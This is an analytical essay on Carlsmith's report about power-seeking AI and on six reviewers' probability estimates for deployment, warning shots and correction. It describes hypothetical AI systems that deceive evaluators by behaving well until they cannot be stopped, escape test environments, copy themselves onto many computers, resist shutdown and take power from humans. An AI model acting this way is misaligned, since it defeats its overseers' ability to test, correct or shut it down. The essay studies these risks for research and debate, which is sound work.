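# Six reviewers of Carlsmith on whether caution, regulation or early failures would stop the deployment of misaligned AI

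## Carlsmith's argument about deployment and the questions put to the reviewers

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will ruin humanity's long-term prospects, by killing people or by permanently taking control of the future from them. One version of this worry is about systems that have goals their designers did not intend and that gather power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split that version into six premises, assigned a probability to each, and estimated about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070.

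Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include research on AI risk. He released the draft on 28 April 2021 with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In the post he said that the views were his own, not his employer's, and were still unstable. A version followed on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. Open Philanthropy meanwhile asked outside readers to review the draft and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance; the philosophers David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Ben Levinstein; and Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. These six reviewers' estimates for the same catastrophe range from 0.00002% to 12%, and some of the other reviewers were far more pessimistic.

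### Terms and premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named for three properties. Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, which beat human champions at the board game Go, makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. An APS system need not surpass humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

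Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it results from the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but its objectives may be fine. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour in which the system tries to gain or keep power. A system is practically PS-misaligned ("PS" stands for power-seeking) if it would do this on at least one input it actually receives in use, and practically PS-aligned if it would not. The same system might therefore be safe in one job and dangerous in another, depending on what it encounters and who is watching.

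Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because other failures are easier to stop. A faulty electricity grid controller can do a lot of harm, but it does not resist engineers who try to switch it off.

Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
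| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than practically PS-misaligned ones that are still superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failure: some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
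| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On these figures, someone who grants the first three premises should put the probability of catastrophe at about 25%, so events at deployment and afterwards remove about three quarters of the remaining risk. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the total for scenarios that do not fit the premises. He treats the figures as rough, and his own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises.

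### Why anyone would deploy a misaligned system

Carlsmith begins his discussion of deployment with an objection to his own case, which is that people usually hold back from using a technology they cannot make safe. If engineers could not build reliable aeroplanes, there would be few crashes, because few people would fly. Similarly, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed cats. Failures are also expensive for the maker, and he puts the direct cost of the 737 MAX crashes at around $20 billion. He accepts all this, and does not expect anyone to deliberately launch a system that is plainly misbehaving. He worries instead about systems that do well enough in testing to look worth using.

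Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence in the world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. If a system breaks out of its test environment and obtains money or computing power outside, he calls this unintentional deployment. He thinks this could happen, but that the main risk comes from deliberate decisions to deploy.

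To analyse those choices, he imagines a laboratory, company or government with a system that is in fact practically PS-misaligned. The developer's decision to deploy depends on how likely it thinks misalignment is, and on how it weighs the gains and losses in either case. Developers may underestimate that likelihood because they tested too little, because conditions after launch differ from the tests, or because the system deceived them. Decision-makers might also suspect that the system is misaligned and deploy it anyway. A misaligned system can earn money or help cure diseases for a while before it causes trouble, and they may expect the trouble to be small or containable. Their reasons not to deploy include legal and regulatory costs, damage to reputation, fear for themselves and their families, and concern for everyone else. Better tests would correct a mistaken belief but would not stop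 decision-makers who know the risk and accept it.

Carlsmith then identifies four factors that make a bad decision more likely, beginning with externalities and competition. A company that deploys a risky system collects the profit while the rest of the world bears most of the risk, as with carbon emissions. One deployment may add little to the danger, but small risks accumulate across many actors. Competition also pushes a developer to cut safety work short to keep a lead. Its competitors do the same, which gives each of them a reason to take still more risk. Carlsmith does not say that this must happen. Drug companies also race to be first, and safety in their industry has not collapsed, possibly because markets, regulators and liability law maintain a minimum standard. He treats whether AI will turn out more like pharmaceuticals or carbon emissions as an empirical question, and he has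 no data that would settle it.

The number of actors matters because some are less cautious than others. Once one developer can build APS systems, others will follow, and even if most are careful, some may be overconfident, unscrupulous or beyond the reach of regulators. Those who spend less on safety could also scale up faster, which would leave the least careful actors with the most powerful systems. Carlsmith grants that more responsible actors may also have more talent and resources, which would work against this.

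His third factor is usefulness, which he illustrates with an analogy that several later exchanges return to. Suppose scientists genetically engineer chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. Given the right rewards, the chimps will design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise winning military or political strategies. They have no wish to help humans for its own sake, and would take power if that brought them more food and entertainment. If a pandemic breaks out and everyone knows the chimps could produce a vaccine quickly, somebody will want to use them. Political candidates and firms that refuse the chimps' advice will lose to their competitors. The chimps may cooperate sincerely at first, but as people use them for more purposes, they will encounter situations in which seizing power would benefit them.

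The analogy assumes misalignment, so it is not evidence that APS systems will be misaligned. It bears only on whether people would leave a dangerous and very useful thing alone. Carlsmith returned to it in a reply he wrote into another reviewer's answers. That reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), had argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the catastrophe scenarios rely either on long-running deception, correlated across AI systems, or on "foom", a sudden runaway growth in capability. Carlsmith was not sure how much deception a takeover strictly requires. He suggested that some of the chimps might end up with a lot of power because they are so profitable, even though their users recognise the danger.

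The fourth factor is deception. A misaligned system with long-term objectives has a reason to behave well in tests, because deployment would give it more influence. Carlsmith expects developers to know this and to catch crude attempts at deception by weaker systems, but he doubts that this experience will carry over to more capable ones. An adult who easily sees through a child's lies is far less likely to see through those of a much cleverer adult. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave after deployment, but some people will take the risk of deploying it.

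### Correction after deployment

Deploying a misaligned system does not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because people may notice the system seeking power and stop it. Carlsmith calls this correction. It is sometimes easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is harder when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

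Much of the earlier writing on AI risk assumed a dramatic "take-off", a jump from modest to very dangerous capability. Carlsmith separates several ideas the word often covers: fast progress, a break with past trends, one actor getting far ahead of the rest, AI speeding up AI research until growth explodes, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. He assumes none of these. Speed still matters to him because it shortens the time between the first visible failures and systems that people can no longer control.

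Carlsmith calls these first visible failures warning shots. Weak systems are the most likely to misbehave where someone will catch them, so he expects a good number of early cases of lying, escape attempts or unauthorised access while the damage is still limited. Some people conclude that if progress is gradual, such cases will prompt an adequate response, and he quotes a 2020 interview with Garfinkel as an example. He finds this too optimistic, for reasons that concern which problems a fix actually solves.

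If developers find that a system lies and train it by penalising the lies they detect, it may stop lying, or it may tell only the lies they would miss. Its observed behaviour improves in both cases, though its objective may not have changed. A more capable system also predicts better which attempts will fail, so open misbehaviour may become rarer without any progress on alignment, and developers may wrongly conclude that the earlier trouble came from a lack of intelligence. Even if everybody understands that current methods are inadequate, some actors may go ahead because they rate the risk lower or want the profit more. Carlsmith again compares this to climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions remained an unsolved problem when he wrote. He admits that harm from AI could be more immediate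 and easier to trace to its source, which weakens the parallel.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope. A misaligned system that seeks power could still fail to get it, because it would face defences, some of them built with AI. A serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or outright bans. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and societies have refrained from human cloning largely for ethical reasons. Such measures, he writes, "could well be enough to avert catastrophe." They could fail if capabilities rise too quickly, or if building systems safely makes careful developers fall behind careless ones. They could also fail because a deployed system may behave well for years, until seeking power openly becomes worth the risk.

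Aschenbrenner had argued that many advanced systems would hold one another in check, as nations and companies do. Carlsmith replied that humans also compete with one another, and that this has not empowered chimpanzees. He also doubted that the world could count on a warning shot frightening enough to bring about a global moratorium, since a system able to cause one might be nearly able to succeed outright. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form on which reviewers wrote their answers, he told Garfinkel that he was more hopeful about correction if humans lost power slowly and piece by piece. He put more weight on scenarios in which some subset of systems gained a decisive advantage, or in which misaligned systems gained power all over the world over perhaps less than five years.

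### How the reviews came about

Open Philanthropy approached a few reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with the draft, in one direction or the other, and wanted the best objections. It chose others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It found some through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford for philosophers and economists, and a few in other ways. It did not prioritise learning what machine learning researchers in particular thought, so the spread of answers does not measure opinion in the field.

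Carlsmith (2021) published most of the reviews, with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021. He added one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and Levinstein's on 10 July 2023, bringing the list to twelve, two of them anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form. In October 2023 Carlsmith added results from 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction, recruited by the company Good Judgment. They were asked a question that was not on the earlier reviewers' form, which was whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different total from the one they would have estimated directly. The question, reproduced in the LessWrong copy of the reviews, addresses the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by splitting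 an event into many steps.

That form followed the order of the draft. For most parts of the argument, Open Philanthropy asked whether the reviewer found the discussion persuasive. It also asked for a rough probability for each of the six premises, then for an overall probability. It told reviewers that short answers were fine. Carlsmith's own six figures appeared in the draft and near the end of the form, so the reviewers' numbers are not independent of his.

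### The missing question about deployment

Open Philanthropy never asked the reviewers how likely it is that somebody deploys a practically PS-misaligned system. Under the heading "Deployment", it asked whether the discussion was persuasive, and then for the probability of premise 3, which it labelled "alignment difficulty". The placement makes some sense, because premise 3 refers to systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy", and Carlsmith's own 40% partly reflects the regulation, liability and testing that would make misaligned systems less attractive. But the premise is about how much harder aligned systems are to build than misaligned ones. A reviewer could think aligned systems are far harder to build and still expect everyone to refrain from using the misaligned ones, or think alignment is fairly easy and still expect reckless people to deploy whatever misaligned systems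 exist.

The probabilities cover the act of deployment only in premise 4, the high-impact failure. This premise requires that someone deploys a misaligned system, that the system meets inputs on which it seeks power, and that the damage passes about $1 trillion before anyone stops it. Open Philanthropy placed the question about this premise after the section on correction. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the premise is false, citing adequate responses to warning shots, limits on what the systems can do, and the strong incentives to avoid such large mistakes. A reviewer who answers 50% may regard deployment as certain and damage on that scale as 50% likely, or the other way round, and readers can only tell which from the written comments.

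## What each of the six reviewers said about deployment and correction

Garfinkel wrote little about deployment because he mostly agreed with Carlsmith. On Open Philanthropy's form he said that he largely accepted Carlsmith's considerations, and that the analogy with engineered chimpanzees had shifted his views a bit. The discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part of the draft, though he already knew many of the other points from earlier versions and conversations, so they had less chance to change his mind. If anything, Carlsmith left him less confident that people would avoid using a dangerous system. He named premise 3, the difficulty of alignment, as their most important disagreement.

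### Garfinkel on training power-seeking away

Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. Garfinkel accepts one version of this idea, that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best course of action would include harmful ways of gaining power. But Carlsmith uses a different version, that if an APS system misbehaves on some inputs because of its objectives, it will very probably also seek power on some inputs. Garfinkel doesn't see why this should be true, since a system could rate one unwanted action too highly and still rate violence and coercion very low.

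He illustrates this with a planning system whose developers want it not to harm its overseers or go through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalise anything close to violence, so the system learns to rate violent plans very badly. But the training environment contains only one fire exit, and the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new environment it remains peaceful but occasionally walks through a fire exit, so it is misaligned without seeking power.

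Carlsmith thought the example useful. The system gives too little weight to a rule unrelated to power, and he agreed that this kind of fault gives much less reason to expect power-seeking. He suggested that objectives about achieving outcomes may be more closely tied to power-seeking than objectives about how to act. His definitions covered both, and he conceded that he should be clearer about this. Garfinkel also wanted to ask directly how likely an APS system is to seek power, without first asking whether it is misaligned in any way. Carlsmith thought this might well be better, since developers could concentrate on removing power-seeking in particular.

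Garfinkel uses a toy car to show that power-seeking need not be hard to prevent just because many objectives favour power. The car first either turns its engine on or leaves it off. If the engine is on, the car can then speed up or slow down by various amounts; otherwise it can only stand still. Nearly every possible objective for the car's movements therefore favours turning the engine on. But if people give negative feedback whenever the engine starts, the car will soon learn to leave it off. Finer control over speed would greatly increase the number of journeys that need a running engine, but it would not make the training any harder.

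The car cannot plan, and Garfinkel called it essentially the simplest case imaginable, so he considered how a more complex system might go wrong. He granted that it might generalise badly from its feedback. For example, developers might penalise it for using doors with "EXIT" in green paint, and it might then walk through one with "EXIT" in red. But he thought that a system penalised for every form of coercion would have to generalise extremely badly before it tried to conquer the world. Chance alone would not explain such an outcome, because only a tiny share of possible policies (rules for choosing actions) lead to successful conquest.

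People might also reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, human judges gave positive feedback to a system that only appeared to grasp an object. Garfinkel doubted that such mistakes would lead to catastrophe. In his view, a helpful assistant would make many clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation before it became competent at conquest, and people would have to keep rewarding these attempts over a fairly long period.

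Carlsmith replied that he was much more concerned that people would reward good behaviour that came from bad reasoning. Suppose training gives a science AI the objective of learning as much science as it can. The system may work out that harming people now would get it stopped, and that it will learn more in the end if it behaves well until nobody can stop it. It then does what its trainers want, and their rewards reinforce that reasoning. The clumsy attempts that Garfinkel expects people to catch never take place. Carlsmith admitted that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", and that he would feel a lot better if he knew such deception would never occur.

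Garfinkel had some sympathy with the idea that planning makes AI more dangerous. He imagined a Bond villain who could learn to take over the world only by trial and error, as people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would notice and stop him. But a system that tests its plans in internal simulations, which people cannot read, might develop a dangerous plan unnoticed. Garfinkel was still confused about how much this added to the risk and wanted more analysis. He used "planning" to mean a process that improves a system's policy through simulated experience, while Carlsmith used it to mean any decision a system makes by modelling the effects of its actions. In Carlsmith's sense, a system could learn to plan by trial and error and then plan something that nobody had rewarded.

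Carlsmith and Garfinkel also disagreed about what human behavior suggests about AI. Carlsmith had observed that human power-seeking fits instrumental convergence. Garfinkel replied that we would expect humans to seek power anyway, because evolution often rewarded violence. He recalled high estimates of violent death, on which the average person who passed on their genes may have committed about a quarter of a murder. Trainers, he argued, would almost never reward an AI for murder and could regularly reward it for letting people switch it off. He added that people refuse to consider some acts despite their evolutionary history. Someone who could achieve a cherished goal by disembowelling an acquaintance with hands and teeth would probably think, "Well, I'm not going to do that." Garfinkel could easily imagine an AI reacting the same way to the idea of killing its user or disabling its off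 switch.

Carlsmith called this possibility one of his main sources of optimism. He thought its success depends on how well developers can define the power-seeking they want to rule out, and on whether the aversion lasts as the system becomes more capable. A system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them instead. Developers also cannot penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they will want the system to do some of those things, such as acquiring useful information.

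Garfinkel's last example is about how naturally a technology fails. Carlsmith had argued that it is generally easier to make something that works than something that works safely, as with aeroplanes. Garfinkel agreed in principle, but pointed out that some failures hardly ever happen by accident. Someone could make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers would cause them to explode. He left open whether AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crash or more like exploding trousers. Carlsmith liked the example, and said that much of the concern about AI assumes that power-seeking is a very natural failure for such systems. He thought the outlook is much better if that assumption is false.

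Garfinkel's examples weaken the step from "most objectives favour power" to "training will produce power-seekers". They do less against Carlsmith's worry about deception, because the toy car cannot plan and Garfinkel stipulates that the system that walks through fire exits has a real aversion to violence. His argument also depends on people watching systems during training and penalising the bad behaviour they see, which is a kind of correction in the laboratory, but not on anyone deciding against deploying a system.

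### Garfinkel on correction after deployment

Garfinkel found Carlsmith's discussion of correction reasonably persuasive, but he had trouble picturing what people would be trying to correct. Apart from dramatic cases in which everyone dies, he was unsure what accidental and permanent disempowerment would look like. It might happen piecemeal, with one set of systems removing a "unit" of human agency one year and another set removing another the next, or all at once through a particular disaster. He thought the difference probably affected whether people could change course, and he could not tell how much weight Carlsmith gave to each possibility.

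Carlsmith agreed that he should be clearer. He was more hopeful about slow, piecemeal cases because humans might notice and coordinate to prevent them, though the coordination might fail. He gave more weight to a faster, worldwide loss of power. This would not require a joint rebellion, because separate incentives, human disadvantages and failures to coordinate could all contribute to it. There might be no single event for people to react to.

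Garfinkel also raised the difficulty of deciding what counts as disempowerment. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains run the economy, and said he could argue either way. Carlsmith tended to regard emulated humans as human. But he accepted that there is an edge case in which new beings take over through voluntary, mutually beneficial trades, even though most humans would not, on reflection, have wanted the result. Correction is harder to define in that case because no single trade is a failure that someone ought to fix.

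Garfinkel had a related problem with premise 4. A trillion dollars of damage might come from a financial crash, a laboratory leak, political unrest or a policy that slows growth, and some of these would require much more frightening misalignment than others. He would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate the probability of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any damage, for instance by running a very successful economy of their own.

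Garfinkel gave one reason for hope about systems already in use. Large tasks such as engineering might fall to thousands of separate AI models working together, much as thousands of people work on a space station. If power-seeking came from the models' interactions rather than from any single model, keeping humans involved at certain points would look much more promising. Garfinkel said this was not a robust view, but Carlsmith was also more optimistic about such cases.

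### Thorstad's review and his later papers

According to Carlsmith's brief summary of Thorstad's review, he wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness the argument needs. He also wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and was sceptical that humans would permanently lose power. The summary includes no reason for that scepticism and doesn't cover caution or regulation. Thorstad has since written at length about instrumental convergence. That work shows how his position developed, but it may not reflect his views when he wrote the review.

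Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would mean the permanent and catastrophic disempowerment of humanity.

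The case for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly support weaker claims. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Fear of failure only partly explains why very few people want to rule the world.

Thorstad does not deny that developers might deploy misaligned systems. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, and such systems would be unsurprising. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering humans, or care so much about something else that an achievable gain outweighed that harm. Thorstad finds no such case among the standard examples. In one, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a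 bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. He accepts that such faults will occur and that some will go undetected, but notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

To show how a more sophisticated system differs, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, about a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, a superintelligent machine gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. GPT-4o rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of how a powerful system would act, because a system hiding its objectives would give the same answer. Thorstad notes that such systems may have an incentive to deceive.

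Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward R(s) in each state s. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total the agent could collect starting from s. They define the power of a state as

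Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is an average over the reward functions that might be the true one. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, because power is about the future, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues then imagine shuffling the rewards among the states. Roughly, they prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer under most shuffles, and that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. An agent that has shut down can do nothing except stay shut down, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

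Thorstad objects that the argument needs a different conclusion from this one. Resistance to shutdown would make a system with catastrophic aims harder to stop, but the theorem does not show that systems will have such aims. "Power" in the formula means only the ability to get whatever the agent values, which might be saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

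Thorstad also doubts that the shuffles reveal much about behaviour. An agent that values shutdown at 3, and every other state at 2 or less, will shut itself down. If the 3 is swapped with the value of a state in another room, the agent will go to that room instead. Most shuffles would send the agent to another room, but it acts on the values it actually has. The number of such shuffles is relevant only if training could easily have produced the shuffled values. Thorstad compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but that does not make him likely to commit one. Garfinkel had made much the same point with the extra speeds of his toy car.

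Another objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the logic of the theorem, most shuffles now favour going to Dreamland. If agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

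Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that power-seeking theorems leave out the judgement of the people who design the systems. He applies this to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources from regions of the universe it values less to regions it values more, and so strips the human region of resources if it gives that region a low weight. But the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, and Thorstad thinks they could set the human weight high, so that the agent would prefer to move resources towards humans. He also objects that the agents in these models are wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so.

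These objections rely on designers to choose sensible values and apply easy fixes. They do not address whether a company would hold back a profitable system that it had doubts about. Thorstad discusses regulation in the 2026 paper, but he argues there that the existing level of policy concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. He does not offer regulation as a reason to expect safety. His case against the leading arguments is good, but it does not show that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false, and assigning it a very low probability would need further support.

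### Wallace, Tarsney, Nanda and Levinstein

Carlsmith's summary of Wallace's review also concerns the stage before deployment, and includes nothing on whether people would deploy a misaligned system or correct its failures. Wallace expected APS systems to take longer to arrive. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely tied to understanding how to build an APS system at all, and he was sceptical that people would teach AI its goals by anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers are unlikely to end up in the situation Carlsmith fears, with a very capable system whose motives they do not understand. Even current language models remain difficult to interpret, as Thorstad acknowledges, which is evidence against Wallace's view, though weaker evidence if APS systems will come from some quite different method.

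Carlsmith describes Tarsney as somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures, but doesn't say why. Tarsney might have expected developers to hold back, systems to meet few dangerous inputs, or people to contain the damage. He also thought it plausible that, in scenarios where AI takes power from humans, humans should have given the systems power and did not. This point concerns whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Garfinkel raised a similar possibility on Open Philanthropy's form, where he wrote that humans might "enslave" AI systems in a morally objectionable way, so that losing power by accident could be the better outcome.

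According to Carlsmith's summary, Nanda thought the deployment discussion focused too much on a rational agent's cost-benefit analysis and too little on biases. Carlsmith had allowed for developers who underestimate the danger, but he treated their mistakes as errors within a calculation of expected gains and losses. Real decision-makers may never make that calculation, or may make it only to justify what they already want to do. Carlsmith does not specify in the summary which biases Nanda had in mind. Bias could make decision-makers reckless or too fearful, so the criticism alone does not imply that deployment is more or less likely.

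He also thought it better to treat warning shots as an explicit, separate variable. Two people could give the same probability for premise 4 even if one thought an early, limited failure very likely but expected a poor response, while the other thought such a failure unlikely but expected it to be effective if it happened. Estimating warning shots separately would reveal this disagreement.

Levinstein, in Carlsmith's summary, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and to advantages humans might have other than intelligence. Both matter for correction, because numerous and strong aligned systems would give people powerful help against misaligned ones, and a less intelligent side may still win if it has other advantages. The summary does not include how Levinstein thought humans or aligned AIs would fare against misaligned ones.

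He also raised the possibility that humans will voluntarily give AIs power. In that case, better tests for hidden misalignment and better defences against theft or attack would help less. This is close to the edge case that Carlsmith discussed with Garfinkel, in which humans lose control through a series of trades they agreed to.

Levinstein also said that humans are not especially power-seeking, which supports Garfinkel's side of the argument about evolution. If evolution, which often rewarded violence and domination, still produced humans who seek power only moderately, then training that consistently penalises both might produce AI systems that seek it less. The comparison is limited because few humans have ever had a realistic chance of taking power over everyone else.

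## Where the six estimates come from

All six reviewers gave probabilities for the first five premises, and all but Wallace gave one for the sixth, so readers can see which premises make a reviewer's total low even when the written comments are brief. Carlsmith published the figures in a summary with the reviews. They are rough because Open Philanthropy asked for only "a loose sense" of each reviewer's view, reasoning that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible".

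| | 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failure | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total | 4 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.15% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | 71% |
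| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 26% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 40% |

### How much depends on correction

Correction matters most in premises 4 and 5. The last column shows the product of their probabilities, which is the probability that misaligned systems permanently disempower nearly everyone if the first three premises are true. Using the product also fits Garfinkel's review, since Garfinkel found the two premises hard to judge separately.

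Wallace, Nanda and Levinstein were all more pessimistic than Carlsmith at this stage. Wallace's 71% is almost three times Carlsmith's 26%. His total is only 2%, mainly because he gave APS systems a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. If we replace that 10% with Carlsmith's 65%, keep Wallace's figures for premises 2 to 5 and treat premise 6 as certain, his total rises to 11%. His 2% is therefore not evidence that he expects people to catch and fix dangerous failures.

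Garfinkel's total is about 13 times lower than Carlsmith's. Dividing Carlsmith's figure for each premise by Garfinkel's splits that gap into factors:

- 2.7 from alignment difficulty
- 2.2 from timelines, meaning whether APS systems become feasible by 2070
- 1.7 from high-impact failure and disempowerment together
- 1.3 from whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Garfinkel and Carlsmith gave the same figure for incentives. If Garfinkel had used Carlsmith's numbers for premises 4 and 5, his total would have risen only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Garfinkel may also have been answering a slightly different question when he gave 15% for alignment difficulty, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. He noted on the form that he was unsure how mild a case could count as PS-misaligned, and that he had assumed some minimum level of seriousness. This stricter reading would make premise 3 less likely, but large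 failures more likely if premise 3 is true.

Tarsney differs most from Carlsmith on premise 4, where he gave 40% and Carlsmith gave 65%. With Carlsmith's figure for that premise, Tarsney's total would be 5.7%, slightly above Carlsmith's own. But on premise 5, Tarsney thought disempowerment somewhat more likely than Carlsmith did if a high-impact failure happens, so using his figures for both premises instead of Carlsmith's lowers his total by a factor of only 1.3.

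Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 400, disempowerment for 80, incentives for 4 and high-impact failure for about 2. His 0.5% for disempowerment is by far the most optimistic answer any of the six gave about events after deployment. But even with Carlsmith's figures for high-impact failure and disempowerment, Thorstad's total would be only 0.004%.

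None of these numbers directly measures trust in human caution, since premise 4 also depends on which inputs the systems receive and how capable they are. A reviewer might give a low estimate for premise 5 because they expect people to build defences with other AI systems, or a high one more because they think AI will be powerful than because they distrust regulators.

### Without the disagreement about timelines

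Much of the spread comes from premise 1, which is about when APS systems arrive and has little to do with whether people can handle them. Setting it to 100% for everyone and keeping their other answers changes the order. Wallace, again with premise 6 taken as certain, rises to about 17%, the highest of the six. Levinstein comes to 15%, Nanda to 14%, Carlsmith to 8%, Tarsney to 6% and Garfinkel to 1.4%, while Thorstad stays near zero at 0.00003%.

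AI progress since 2021 makes Wallace's 10% and Garfinkel's 30% look much too low. By late 2026, AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Scientific research is among the tasks that count towards Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, though it is still debatable whether any current system has the planning and strategic awareness the definition also requires. But with more than four decades left before 2070, 100% is now a better approximation than either reviewer's figure.

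The recalculation holds the other answers fixed, but a reviewer who changed their mind about timelines might change those too. Wallace doubted that people would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. If APS systems come from methods like today's, that doubt was misplaced, and his 30% for alignment difficulty may be too low as well. Early arrival also leaves less time for safety research. Nate Soares, one of the most pessimistic of the other reviewers and a co-author of the 2015 resource model that Thorstad criticised, gave a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070 in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In reply to a question from Carlsmith, he said the odds would be much better if APS systems came after 2070.

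### Whether multiplying premises gives too low an answer

All these totals come from multiplying conditional probabilities, and some critics think people who do this usually end up too low. The multiplication itself is valid. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and the same rule extends to six. The multiple-stage fallacy is an alleged mistake in how people estimate the later terms. To estimate the third, they have to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened, and ask what else would probably be true there. The critics think people tend to keep their present view of the world and change it too little.

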